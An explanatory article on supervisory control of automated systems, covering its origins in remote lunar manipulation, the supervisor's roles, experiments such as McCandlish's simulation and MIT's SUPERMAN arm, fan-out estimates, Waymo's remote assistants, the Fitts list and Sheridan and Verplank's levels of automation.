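# Supervisory control of automated systems, and why it centres on guiding the machine

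## From steering a machine to supervising it

In supervisory control, a person gives a computer intermittent instructions, and the computer follows them to control a process continuously. Airline pilots do this when they set an altitude on the autopilot, as do operators in the control room of a chemical plant. The person, called the supervisor, plans the work, gives the instructions, watches what happens, steps in when necessary and learns from the result. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked out the idea in the 1960s while studying how someone on Earth might operate a mechanical arm on the Moon. Engineers have since applied it to aircraft, power stations, vehicles and weapons, and lately to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, such as running code or using websites.

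Supervisory control is a subject within human factors, the study of how well equipment suits the people who use it. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, divided the field's history since the Second World War into three waves. Researchers first studied displays and controls, such as whether a pilot could read the dial or reach the lever. They then modelled person and machine together, using the equations of control engineering. The third wave came with the computer, which brought machines that a person oversees and no longer steers. Sheridan and Hennessy acknowledged that engineers were "neophytes" at designing these systems, although government and industry were already adopting them.

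### The feedback loop

Control engineers describe steering as a feedback loop with four parts. The process is whatever needs controlling, such as an aircraft's height. A sensor measures it, a controller compares the measurement with the goal and works out a correction, and an actuator applies the correction. The cycle then repeats.

Suppose an aircraft should be at 10,000 feet and the altimeter reads 9,900. The error, *e*, is the target minus the measurement, here 100 feet. In the simplest scheme the controller applies a correction *u* in proportion to the error:

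*u* = *K* × *e*

The gain, *K*, sets how strongly the controller reacts. As the aircraft climbs back, the error shrinks, and the correction shrinks with it. The aircraft returns slowly if *K* is too small, but if *K* is too large, the lag in its response makes it overshoot and oscillate around the target. Real autopilots follow more elaborate rules but use the same loop.

In manual control, the controller is a person. The pilot continually reads the altimeter, judges the error in height and moves the control column to correct it. The column moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. If the pilot looks away to study a map, nobody is correcting the height.

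Automatic control takes the person out of the control loop. Many aircraft, for example, have a yaw damper, a device that suppresses side-to-side swinging of the nose. Its designer set the goal, and the pilot has no adjustments to make in flight except to switch it on.

Supervisory control lies between the two. The pilot sets one knob to 10,000 feet and another to a heading of 270 degrees, due west, and engages the autopilot. The autopilot then measures how far the aircraft is from these settings and adjusts the control surfaces many times a second. This fast cycle is the inner loop. In the slower outer loop, the pilot glances at the instruments, considers whether 10,000 feet is still the right height, and dials in another if it is not. The pilot can now study the map for half a minute without losing altitude, and spends little effort on steering by hand and more on judging what the aircraft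 should be doing.

A machine can be much simpler than an autopilot and still be supervised. For Sheridan and Hennessy, the simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button. A few relays were closing the doors automatically, and one human decision reversed them. Systems at the other end of the range advise the supervisor in text and graphics and interpret complicated commands. Robotics engineers also treat control as a matter of degree. Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, places direct control, in which the user moves the robot without automated help, at one extreme and supervisory control at the other.

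### A strict definition and a looser one

Sheridan and Hennessy give two definitions of supervisory control, which differ in how much the computer must do before the person counts as a supervisor. In the strict sense, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through sensors, actuators and its surroundings. An altitude-holding autopilot meets this definition. When a gust pushes the aircraft down, the autopilot detects the loss of height and corrects it without waiting for the pilot.

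The looser sense also includes computers that only process information or commands. A flight director, for instance, calculates the pitch and bank that would bring an aircraft onto a chosen path and shows them as bars on the pilot's display, but the pilot must still move the controls. Other computers expand a short command into detailed actions. For example, a computer can calculate the joint angles a robot arm needs to move its hand ten centimetres forward. If the computer then moves the joints without checking where the hand ends up, engineers call the action open-loop, and it will not be corrected if something knocks the arm aside.

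Unlike an open-loop computer, one that closes the loop can respond to new information with only a blanket authorisation from the supervisor. The two may look alike to the supervisor, who sees the process and acts on it only through the computer. A supervisor who wrongly believes that the arm checks its own position has no reason to check whether it missed its target. The strict definition of supervisory control covers the machines that are harder to oversee, because a machine that closes its own loop keeps reacting to events that the supervisor has not yet seen.

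Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a history that ends in 1985, describes how remotely operated machines moved from one end of this range to the other. People first worked on the task with their hands, and later through displays and controls. Designers then added a computer between the person and the task to improve the displays and carry out commands open-loop. Next, the computer began to close the loop itself for short periods, and to answer the operator's questions or run simulations on request. Designers later split the computing between one computer near the person, which helps with planning, programming and diagnosis, and another at the task, which does the fast work. In the last step, one person oversees several machines, each with its own task computer. Sheridan and Hennessy particularly emphasise this branching of control, and call it a proven principle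 of organisation in both physical and biological systems.

### The supervisor's five roles

Sheridan breaks the supervisor's work into five roles: planning, teaching (or instructing) the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning. A flight shows each of them.

Planning starts before take-off. The pilot weighs fuel, weather and terrain, picks a cruising altitude, and breaks the climb into subgoals: reach 6,000 feet, hold there until clear of other traffic, then climb to 10,000. The pilot also plans which parts of the flight to give to the autopilot and when to switch it off.

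To teach the autopilot, the pilot has to put that plan into terms the machine can use. A basic autopilot has no setting for "keep well away from that storm", so the pilot must work out a heading and a height that will have this effect. A more expressive language may not make this easier. McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, a report from the MIT laboratory where Ferrell also worked, quotes an earlier author who saw a paradox here: the closer the input language comes to ordinary speech, the more work a person must do to fit the request to what the system can do.

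Monitoring means checking that the aircraft levels off at 10,000 feet and keeps its heading. It includes small adjustments, such as turning the heading knob a few degrees to allow for a crosswind, while the autopilot stays in control. How much a supervisor checks depends on trust. Sheridan and Hennessy note that operators act on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. An operator who doubts a reliable machine wastes time inspecting its low-level functions, and past some point will prefer to do the job by hand.

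If the aircraft climbs through 10,000 feet without levelling off, the pilot intervenes by disconnecting the autopilot and pushing the nose down. The supervisor also interrupts automatic control to end one task and begin another, or to let someone carry out repairs. Sheridan's short later essay *Automation* lists diagnosis as a separate role between monitoring and intervening. This fits the example well, because the pilot has to work out whether the autopilot has failed, the altimeter is wrong or somebody set the target altitude to 11,000 feet.

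People sometimes share the job of intervening with automatic systems. In a nuclear power station, electronic safeguards respond to the most extreme abnormalities, for instance by inserting boron rods or injecting coolant at high pressure. The human supervisor takes the follow-up actions and handles less threatening faults alone. Sheridan and Hennessy recorded the prevailing belief in 1984 that people were far better than any computer at finding the best course in unusual circumstances. They said this was partly because engineers could not write equations for such situations or quantify a good outcome.

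In the last step of the cycle, the supervisor learns from how the machine performed. For example, a pilot who finds that the autopilot levels off abruptly after a steep climb can ask for a gentler climb on the next flight.

The supervisor's roles run on different timescales. The supervisor alternates between monitoring and small adjustments at very short intervals, takes longer to give new instructions after an intervention, and may not use what they learn to change the plan until the next flight. These roles all belong to the outer loop, and even the fastest is slow compared with an autopilot, which makes corrections many times a second.

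### An arm on the Moon

The idea of supervisory control grew out of the problem of handling materials remotely, not out of work on cockpits. In the 1940s Ray Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, developed pairs of mechanical arms for handling radioactive material. The operator moved one arm outside a sealed chamber, and a linkage made its partner inside copy the movement. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that motors soon replaced the linkages and closed-circuit television replaced the viewing window, so the operator could sit any distance away. The navy fitted such arms to submarines, and offshore oil firms used them in place of divers.

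All of this was still manual control, in which a person guided the machine second by second over a nearly instant connection. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and as long to return, so someone on Earth who moves a robotic arm there sees the result more than two and a half seconds later, by which time the arm may have hit something. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had already measured how delay lengthens a simple handling task.

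Four years later, in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) wrote that a manipulator for "the moon and beyond" would have to overcome both the delay and the operator's inability to observe its surroundings directly. They proposed a computer-controlled unit at the remote site, "capable of making limited decisions of its own but supervised from home base".

The proposal works because it keeps the fast control loop on the Moon. Under manual control, every correction requires two trips between the Moon and Earth, one for the picture and one for the command. With a computer beside the arm, the signals that need a quick response travel only between the arm's sensors, the computer and the motors. The delay remains in the outer loop, where it slows the operator in assigning jobs and finding out how they went.

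McCandlish built a small version of this on a laboratory computer. The operator used knobs and switches to steer a pair of fingers on a screen, pick up a block and put it in a hole. Three parts of the job needed precision, and McCandlish wrote a routine for each that the operator could call up: grasping and lifting the block, finding the hole, and lowering and releasing the block. While a routine ran, the program ignored the operator's steering. The operator could switch the routine off at any moment, and otherwise got control back when it finished.

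Ferrell and Sheridan compared the new relationship to that between a manager and staff. The manager gives general directions, which the staff turn into detailed actions, and the staff summarize the detailed results for the manager. How closely a manager must be involved depends on how capable the staff are, and the same holds for a supervisor and a computer. McCandlish likewise described an "operator" who becomes a "supervisor" and gives complex instructions to a machine, which either carries them out or, if it cannot, requests further instructions.

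The analogy gave designers a goal. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted the computer to behave somewhat like a good assistant. It would supply the information a decision needs and no more, in the clearest form, alert the supervisor to trouble, and suggest courses of action or at least explain what each would lead to. They added that such a computer would need a model of the system and a model of the supervisor's preferences and style of deciding.

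But the office analogy also fixes who sets the goals and who carries them out. Human staff sometimes tell a manager that a goal is bad, and they often know enough about its purpose to improvise when the instructions don't cover a situation, but McCandlish's routines could do neither.

The idea soon extended beyond lunar work. Sheridan notes that supervision had advantages even without any delay, wherever a machine had to react faster than a distant operator could to avoid a collision or a dropped object. The machine does not have to be far away, either. A pilot sits inside the aircraft that the autopilot is flying, but has the same relationship to the autopilot that Ferrell and Sheridan described between an operator and a lunar arm.

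The name has two other uses. In industry, it is part of SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), equipment that operators use to oversee pipelines, waterworks and similar plant from a central point. In mathematics, it refers to a theory Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published in 1987, in which the "supervisor" is an automatically constructed rule that blocks some of a system's possible events to keep its behaviour within a specification.

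Sheridan keeps the person in charge and studies how that person can direct the machine well, whereas researchers in a rival tradition study the joint performance of person and machine.

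## What supervision gains over direct control

Supervisory control began as a way to work around the delay in operating a remote arm. Researchers at MIT measured how much time the delay adds and built two systems to see how much of that time a computer beside the arm could save. They also used the second system to test whether supervision is useful when there is no delay.

### Moving and waiting

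In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) inserted a delay between a control arm and the remote arm that copied its movements. Most operators adopted the same strategy without instruction, which Ferrell called "move-and-wait". They made a movement, stopped, and waited for feedback before making the next one. The operator works open-loop during each movement and checks the result during the pause.

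Operators who keep moving can overshoot because they see the arm short of its target, keep pushing, and find out seconds later that it has gone past. They then pull it too far the other way, and the arm swings back and forth like an aircraft whose autopilot gain is too high. McCandlish saw this happen once, when an inexperienced operator tried to move a heavy simulated block with a 3.2-second delay.

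People can work through very short delays without stopping. Two of McCandlish's subjects could not detect a delay of about a quarter of a second, and refused to believe there was one. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study aimed at remote surgery, people began to alternate between moving and pausing once the delay passed about 1.5 seconds. They took longer but kept their accuracy. When the experimenters made them keep pace, accuracy tended to fall sharply beyond that delay, and some people could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed.

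Because the operator pauses for about the same time after each movement, a simple sum gives the length of the whole job:

*T* = *T*₀ + *n* × *d*

*T*₀ is the time the job takes without delay, *n* is the number of waits and *d* is the round-trip delay. Ferrell could accurately predict completion times under delay from measurements made without it.

Suppose that a job on the Moon would take 20 seconds with no delay, and that an operator on Earth stops ten times to check progress. Each stop adds a 2.6-second wait for the signal's round trip, so the job takes 46 seconds. With a computer beside the arm that does the job on a single command, the operator waits for only one round trip. The job then takes 22.6 seconds if the computer handles the arm as fast as the operator would. Even if the computer took 43 seconds to do the work, the job would still finish sooner than under direct control.

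Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested Ferrell's rule on an arm that could move its hand in any direction and turn it about any axis, as a human arm can. Ferrell's arm could only move in two directions and open and close its grip. To delay the picture by 3.5 seconds, Black ran one videotape through two recorders. The first recorded the camera's view, and the second, 26 inches further along the tape, played it back. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg, 360 times in all, half of them with the delay.

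The delayed jobs took roughly ten times as long. As in Ferrell's work, the time rose linearly with the number of waits, and Black noted that each wait added slightly more time than the delay itself. The waits were most frequent where the job needed precision. The students carried an object across the table in a few large movements, then lined it up in many small ones, stopping after each. Stopping was hard work because they had to hold the control arm still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and even breathing could shift it.

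Black also gave a round-trip delay of five to six seconds for lunar work through a relay satellite, which is longer than a direct signal would take. Ten such waits would total almost a minute.

### Easier, but not faster

In McCandlish's simulation, the operator could call up routines for the three delicate parts of putting a block in a hole. McCandlish and two other people first did the job by hand, without the routines, with delays of up to 12.8 seconds. They averaged between 72 and 91 seconds with no delay and between 230 and 287 seconds with the longest one. The extra time was equivalent to waiting out the longest delay 11 to 17 times in each run, and the routines ought to have removed many of these waits.

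Two of the three people then did the job with all the routines available. The table gives their averages over 10 to 15 successful runs in each condition. Subject A repeated the long-delay runs by hand after using the routines, and the table includes both results.

| | No delay, by hand | No delay, with routines | 12.8 s delay, by hand | 12.8 s delay, with routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject A, seconds | 90 | 140 | 260, then 210 | 207 |
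| Subject B, seconds | 91 | 129 | 230 | 286 |
| Subject A, commands | 20.0 | 18.7 | 32.2, then 30.3 | 20.5 |
| Subject B, commands | 22.0 | 17.1 | 24.2 | 16.4 |

With no delay, the routines made the job about 50% slower, which irritated both subjects. With the long delay, the routines cut the number of commands by about a third but did not clearly save time. Subject A did no better with the routines than in the later runs by hand, and subject B did worse.

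The arithmetic of move-and-wait helps to explain this. The routines were slow, partly because they stopped everything before each new step, and they added 40 to 50 seconds to a run even when there was no delay. Each wait took 12.8 seconds, so the routines had to save the operator three or four waits to make up that time. Judging by their figures, subject A saved about four waits, which was enough to break even, and subject B saved none. McCandlish observed that the operators kept waiting for confirmation even though the computer was doing the delicate work. They wanted to see that a routine was doing what they had intended.

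The routines did not make McCandlish's subjects faster, but both subjects called them very useful at the long delay. They found the job much easier and looked less strained, and subject A objected to going back to manual control. Results from two people on one simulated task cannot show how common this is, but they do show that giving fewer commands does not necessarily shorten the job.

In the early runs, the subjects still had to judge distances and timing before starting each routine, although less exactly than before. At first, though, they assumed that the computer now did the job and that they only had to press switches.

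### How SUPERMAN takes off a nut

Twelve years later another MIT group tried supervision on a real arm. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) concerns work on the sea bed, where an operator on a ship controls an arm on an uncrewed vehicle. Such arms were cheaper to run at depth than divers and put nobody in danger, but divers worked about four times as fast on average.

Thurston Brooks, then a master's student, connected a mechanical arm to a small computer and called the system SUPERMAN, for "supervisory manipulation". The operator programs it largely by demonstration, moving the arm to a position and pressing a button to record it. Other buttons add commands such as "grasp", "open" and "go to". To teach the arm to take a nut off a bolt, the operator builds up this sequence:

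1. Move the hand onto the nut and grip it.
2. Turn the hand 180 degrees.
3. Pull back a short way along the bolt.
4. Measure the force on the arm. If it exceeds a set level, the nut is still on the bolt.
5. In that case, move the hand forward again, let go, and return to step 1.
6. If the force is below the set level, the nut is free. Stop, still holding it.

The force measurement closes the inner loop, so the same program works for a nut that is nearly off and for one that needs ten more turns. Without it, the operator would have to know in advance how many half-turns the nut needed, or watch the picture and decide after each one. Instead, the operator only has to find the nut, line up the hand and press a button.

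Brooks also had to deal with nuts in different places. The operator can mark a program as "relative", and the computer then shifts every recorded position to match where the hand is when the program starts. A program to drop something in a box is "absolute", because the box is fixed to the vehicle and never moves relative to the arm. The operator can join the two, so that pressing one button makes the arm take off a nut, put it in the box and return.

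A more elaborate program screws in a bolt and distinguishes three outcomes. If turning takes too much force during the first revolution, the bolt has gone in crooked. After that revolution the arm pulls back, and if the bolt comes away freely, the threads have not caught. Otherwise the arm keeps turning until the bolt is tight.

The computer monitors the force on every joint throughout. If the arm hits something, the computer backs it away, sounds a series of beeps and waits for the operator to decide whether to go on. The operator can also take over at any time by pulling on the control. When the control was a replica of the remote arm, a sudden handover would have made the remote arm jump to match the replica, which had not moved while the computer was working. SUPERMAN accepts this mismatch at first and removes it gradually as the operator moves.

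### Supervision without any delay

Brooks and Sheridan compared supervision with four kinds of manual control. In the crudest, the operator pressed switches that moved the remote hand along or around one axis at a time. In the next, the operator set the hand's speed with a joystick. In the other two, the operator moved a replica arm and the remote arm copied its movements. Only one of these replicas had force feedback, which let the operator feel a pipe push back when the remote hand pressed against it.

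The six tasks were typical of undersea work: fetching a tool from a rack, putting it back, removing a nut, sorting 13 blocks into two buckets by size, opening or closing a valve, and filling a bucket with a shovel. The operators watched through one camera or two. Brooks had hoped to add a delay and a slow picture but ran out of time, so the experiment showed manual control at its best.

Only seven people took part. One was Brooks, who had built the system and had more than 200 hours of practice. Four others had trained for about 20 hours on average, and two were beginners with three hours each. No task had more than three subjects, and the valve and the digging had one each. Trying every combination five times would have taken 1,120 runs. Brooks and Sheridan reduced this to 680, partly by calculating some of the supervised results. For the nut and the valve, they timed how long a person took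 to bring the hand into place and added the computer's fixed working time. For errors, they counted only the collisions during the person's part of the task, which assumes that the computer caused none.

Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, a shorter account of the experiment, concluded that supervision did better than every kind of manual control but one. The replica arm with force feedback was slightly faster than supervision, although more prone to errors. The results for each task are less tidy:

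| Task | Manual controls that were faster than supervision | Errors under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a tool | Replica arm with force feedback | Fewer, but barely so against the replica arm with force feedback |
| Returning a tool | Replica arm with force feedback | Fewer, except against the replica arm with force feedback |
| Removing a nut | Replica arm with force feedback | Fewer than with any manual control |
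| Sorting blocks | Both replica arms | Fewer, but some blocks went to the wrong bucket |
| Turning a valve | None with one camera; the simpler controls with two | Far fewer |
| Digging | Both replica arms | None |

Supervision helped most in the two tool tasks, because the rack was always in the same place and the operator only had to press a button. Supervision helped least in sorting and digging, where the operator had to line up the hand again for every block or shovelful and a sense of touch made little difference. In those tasks, a person with a replica arm could just reach out, grab and drop.

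Brooks and Sheridan saw no reason in principle why the computer should lose to a human operator, since it could copy the best path an operator had ever taken and be at least as fast. In practice it spent time converting coordinates, planning movements and checking sensors, and it followed rigid paths while people blended one movement into the next. Those calculations were slow on a 1970s computer, so its narrow loss to the force-feedback arm is little evidence of the limits of supervision.

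Supervision changed the kinds of mistakes people made as well as their number. Operators under manual control bumped into things and dropped them. Operators supervising the arm as it sorted blocks sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the arm carried the block to the wrong bucket. An operator moving the block manually would have had several seconds to notice the mistake.

Beginners gained more from supervision than trained operators did, perhaps because a saved program carries some of its writer's skill. A beginner who can place the hand on a nut can then use a practised method to remove it.

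Brooks and Sheridan also noticed that their subjects complained of tiredness and boredom during the manual runs and rested between them. The supervised runs followed one another without a break, and the experimenters noted no such complaints. McCandlish's subjects had also found the work less of a strain, so the two studies agree more clearly on this point than on speed. The researchers did not measure fatigue directly in either study.

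The experiment timed finding the object and doing the work, but not writing the program. Sheridan and a colleague, William Verplank, had suggested that, once programming time was included, supervision would be slower than manual control on simple jobs and faster on complicated ones. Brooks and Sheridan looked for this pattern and could neither confirm nor rule it out. Repetition matters as much as complexity. If a program takes ten minutes to write and saves 20 seconds on each nut, the operator makes up the programming time by the thirtieth nut. An operator with only one nut to remove should use manual control, unless a delay makes that very slow or a good control arm can't reach the nut.

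### One person, several machines

While SUPERMAN unscrews a nut, its operator only has to watch, and could use this time to start a second arm on another nut. Someone controlling the arm manually could not leave the controls to do this. Supervision can therefore save time even when the computer is slower than a person, provided the supervisor is free to run several other machines.

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can run at once. A simple estimate needs only two quantities. Unattended time is how long a machine can work usefully before it needs help, and attention time is how long the person then takes to set it going again:

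fan-out = (unattended time + attention time) / attention time

If a machine runs for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, its full cycle lasts 10 minutes and occupies the supervisor for one of them, so the fan-out is (9 + 1) / 1 = 10. The supervisor can attend to ten such machines in turn and return to the first just as it stops. Designers can raise the fan-out by making the machine run longer between visits or need less help at each one. An 18-minute run with 1 minute of help gives a fan-out of 19, as does a 9-minute run with half a minute of help.

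The estimate of ten assumes perfect timing, with each machine stopping just as the supervisor finishes with the one before. Real machines need help at irregular intervals. Sometimes three stop at once and two must wait, and at other times all are running and the supervisor is idle. If running and helping times vary randomly around averages of 9 minutes and 1 minute, the standard queueing model for one repairer and several machines gives an average wait of about two minutes with ten machines. Each machine is then stopped for a quarter of the time, either waiting or getting help.

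Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of uncrewed aircraft, corrected the formula by adding waiting time to attention time:

fan-out = unattended time / (attention time + waiting time) + 1

With no waiting, the formula again gives ten machines. With a two-minute wait it gives 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4, which is too low because a supervisor with only four machines would not keep them waiting that long. With six machines the average wait is about 0.7 minutes, and the formula gives 9 / (1 + 0.7) + 1, or a little over six, so the estimate settles at about six machines.

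Aircraft also wait for reasons other than queues. A supervisor who turns to a new aircraft needs time to recall what it was doing. An aircraft may also need help without the supervisor realising it, because they have lost situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, counting all these waits cut the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise by up to 67%, and loss of situation awareness was the main cause. Adding machines therefore also adds chances to miss a failure, which can happen even with a single machine.

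Robotaxis now use supervisory control on city streets. Waymo, an American company that runs driverless cars, told US Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any one time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. When a car meets something puzzling, such as a blocked lane, it sends the assistants a question. They answer but do not steer, and the car keeps driving itself, using the answer. If every car were on the road at once, each could get an average of at most about 84 seconds of an assistant's time per hour.

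Such a ratio works as long as the cars need help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but some still asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said that these requests spiked and created a backlog, and that cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

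## How work and authority are divided between person and machine

Waymo gave its cars the work of driving but kept some of the authority for its staff, who received requests from the cars at dead traffic lights. Anyone who designs a supervised system must decide which tasks go to the person and which to the machine, and how much the machine may decide on its own. Engineers call the first of these decisions function allocation, a practice older than supervisory control.

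### Fitts's list

Most accounts of function allocation begin with a study of American air traffic control. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, tried to work out what people should do as the system became more automatic. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited the work, which ten psychologists wrote together. They listed six abilities in which people seemed to surpass the machines of the time, and five in which machines seemed to surpass people:

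| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
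| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some of these entries rested on measurements. For example, a person can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night. In one experiment, pilots in flight wore blindfolds until they had lost their bearings and then looked at their instruments. They took 1.55 seconds on average to start levelling the aircraft. An autopilot would have reacted much sooner. Fitts and colleagues admitted that other entries were "little better than informed opinions".

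To allocate functions by comparison, a designer lists everything the system must do, judges whether a person or a machine would do each task better, and assigns it accordingly. In a control tower, the machine would calculate arrival times and the controller would handle unprecedented emergencies. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes two other traditional methods. In leftover allocation, the designer automates everything possible and gives people the rest. In economic allocation, the designer automates a function only if the machine costs less than hiring someone. Neither method considers what people are good at, and operators may end up with a jumble of duties and be unsure which are theirs.

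In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan pointed out a flaw in dividing work by comparing people with machines. To make the comparison, the designer must describe the person's work in mechanical terms. But once engineers can describe a task that exactly, they can usually build a machine to do it better, so the method tends to remove the person altogether. Fitts had noticed the same paradox in 1962, by which time he called the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

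Designers kept using the Fitts list anyway. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, cite a 1997 review in which the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique. They defend it as a simple theory that correctly predicts that engineers automate routine work. They also answer Jordan's paradox by arguing that the human strengths on the list include abilities, such as judgement, that nobody could describe mechanically.

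That answer is weaker now. Engineers can train a machine to recognise faces from examples, without first describing how a person does it. De Winter and Dodou acknowledged in 2011 that computers could beat people at recognising faces under some conditions, but still saw pattern recognition, induction and improvisation as the human part of highly automated systems. AI systems now do a good deal of all three. Fitts and colleagues had allowed for something like this. They compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that they could not foresee what engineers would build.

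They also considered how to divide up the whole job of traffic control, and set out four possibilities:

- fully automatic control
- automatic control with a human monitor
- semi-automatic control in which people perform the critical functions
- human control with better displays and computers

They were especially wary of using people as monitors, because people with little to do become bored and inattentive. They preferred to have machines monitor people, for instance with equipment that would stop a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. A dozen years later, the engineers who developed supervisory control made monitoring one of the person's main duties.

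### Sharing a task or handing it over

Fitts's list assigns each function permanently to either the person or the machine, which would be unworkable in an airliner. Inagaki illustrates this with two functions, steering the aircraft's course and managing its height. Pilots usually do both during take-off, may give the height to the automation in the climb, often hand over both in the cruise, and may take one back for the descent. With a permanent assignment, the designer would have to choose one arrangement for the whole flight, either giving both functions to the pilots, giving both to the automation, or splitting them one way or the other.

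Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, developed a more flexible scheme for remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In shared control, the person and the computer work on the same task at the same time. The computer either relieves the person, by making the work easier, or extends what the person can do. In traded control, one hands the whole task to the other. The computer then either backs the person up, ready to take over if they fail, or replaces them.

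Cars provide examples of all four. A lane-keeping system that adds a gentle turning force to the steering wheel relieves the driver, and power brakes extend the driver's strength. Automatic emergency braking backs up the driver by acting when the driver has failed to brake. A driverless taxi replaces the driver. Inagaki adds another form of sharing, called partitioning, in which the driver steers while cruise control manages the speed.

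McCandlish's block-moving routines were a form of traded control, because the program ignored the operator's steering while a routine ran. Trading control requires a handover, and somebody has to decide when it happens. Under shared control, a driver using a lane-keeping system keeps their hands on the wheel, so there may be no handover, but the driver and the system can steer against each other. If the system mistakes a repaired crack in the road for a lane marking, the driver has to overpower it.

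In adaptive automation, a computer decides when to shift tasks between itself and the person, using set criteria such as the person's workload or performance. Inagaki contrasts this with a landing in which the allocation changes for other reasons. The pilots have prepared for an automatic landing from the south, but a strong wind forces them to approach from the north, over mountains. The runway in that direction lacks the equipment for an automatic landing, so they must switch off the autopilot and fly by hand just when they are under most pressure. An adaptive system would try to give them less to do then, but the pilots might not want a computer to decide when they are overloaded. Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, therefore distinguishes how much a machine does from who has the authority to change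 the allocation.

### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank are better known for another part of their 1978 report, a scale of ten levels of automation. It grades how much of the deciding and acting a designer leaves to the computer:

| Level | What the person and the computer do |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
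| 3 | The computer also suggests an option, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and takes it if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if they ask |
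| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides what to tell the person |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job and, if it does, whether to tell the person |

Most later writers print a shorter version with more extreme ends, in which the computer gives no help at level 1 and ignores the person at level 10.

A single step on the scale can change what a person has to do. In intensive care, for example, a pump may infuse a drug to keep up a patient's blood pressure. When the pressure drops, the pump's computer works out that the patient needs a higher dose. At level 5, it displays the new dose and waits for the nurse to press a button. At level 6, it displays the dose, sounds a tone, and makes the change after one minute unless the nurse cancels it. At level 7, it makes the change at once and then reports it.

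The computer does the same calculation at each level, and a nurse at the bedside might hardly notice the difference between levels 5 and 6. The difference matters when the nurse is busy with another patient and does not respond. At level 5 the dose stays as it was, and the patient's pressure stays low until the nurse returns. At level 6 the dose goes up after a minute, which is better for the patient if the pressure has really fallen but dangerous if a loose sensor has given a false reading. When the nurse is absent, level 7 differs from level 6 only in raising the dose without the minute's delay.

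A designer choosing between levels 5 and 6 therefore needs to know how often the nurse will be away and whether a wrong dose would do more harm than a late one. Some of Waymo's cars were in effect working at level 5 during the power cut, because they had an action ready but were waiting for approval.

### Four stages, each with its own level

The ten levels mix several kinds of work. Working out options is a mental task, choosing one is a decision, and carrying it out is an action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated the work into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree:

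1. Acquiring information, as radar does.
2. Analysing it, for example by predicting where an aircraft will be in a minute.
3. Selecting a decision.
4. Carrying out the action.

An airliner's collision-avoidance system shows why this helps. It picks up signals from nearby aircraft and works out whether any is on a collision course, with no help from the pilots. If one is, the system announces a single manoeuvre, such as "climb, climb, climb". Inagaki puts this decision at level 4, because the pilots should begin to climb within five seconds but may ignore the advice if they are sure it is wrong. The system Inagaki describes cannot move the aircraft's controls, so the pilots carry out the manoeuvre. Airbus later connected the system to the autopilot on some of its aircraft, which automated the action and left the other three stages unchanged.

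SUPERMAN, the MIT arm that removed nuts, divided the work in almost the opposite way. The operator looked for the nut on a screen and decided what to do with it, and the computer did most of the physical work. Both systems might be rated around the middle of the scale if a single number were used, although they leave opposite parts of the job to the person. Someone who must react to an announcement within five seconds needs different training and displays from someone who searches a picture for a nut.

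Automating even the first stage can affect the person's authority, because people can only act on what they know. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the sensors may detect it at once, but the fire bell does not sound until the aircraft reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet, or a set time has passed. The designers delayed the bell to avoid startling the pilots when it was too late to stop safely on the runway. They made that choice in advance on the pilots' behalf, although the pilots remain in command.

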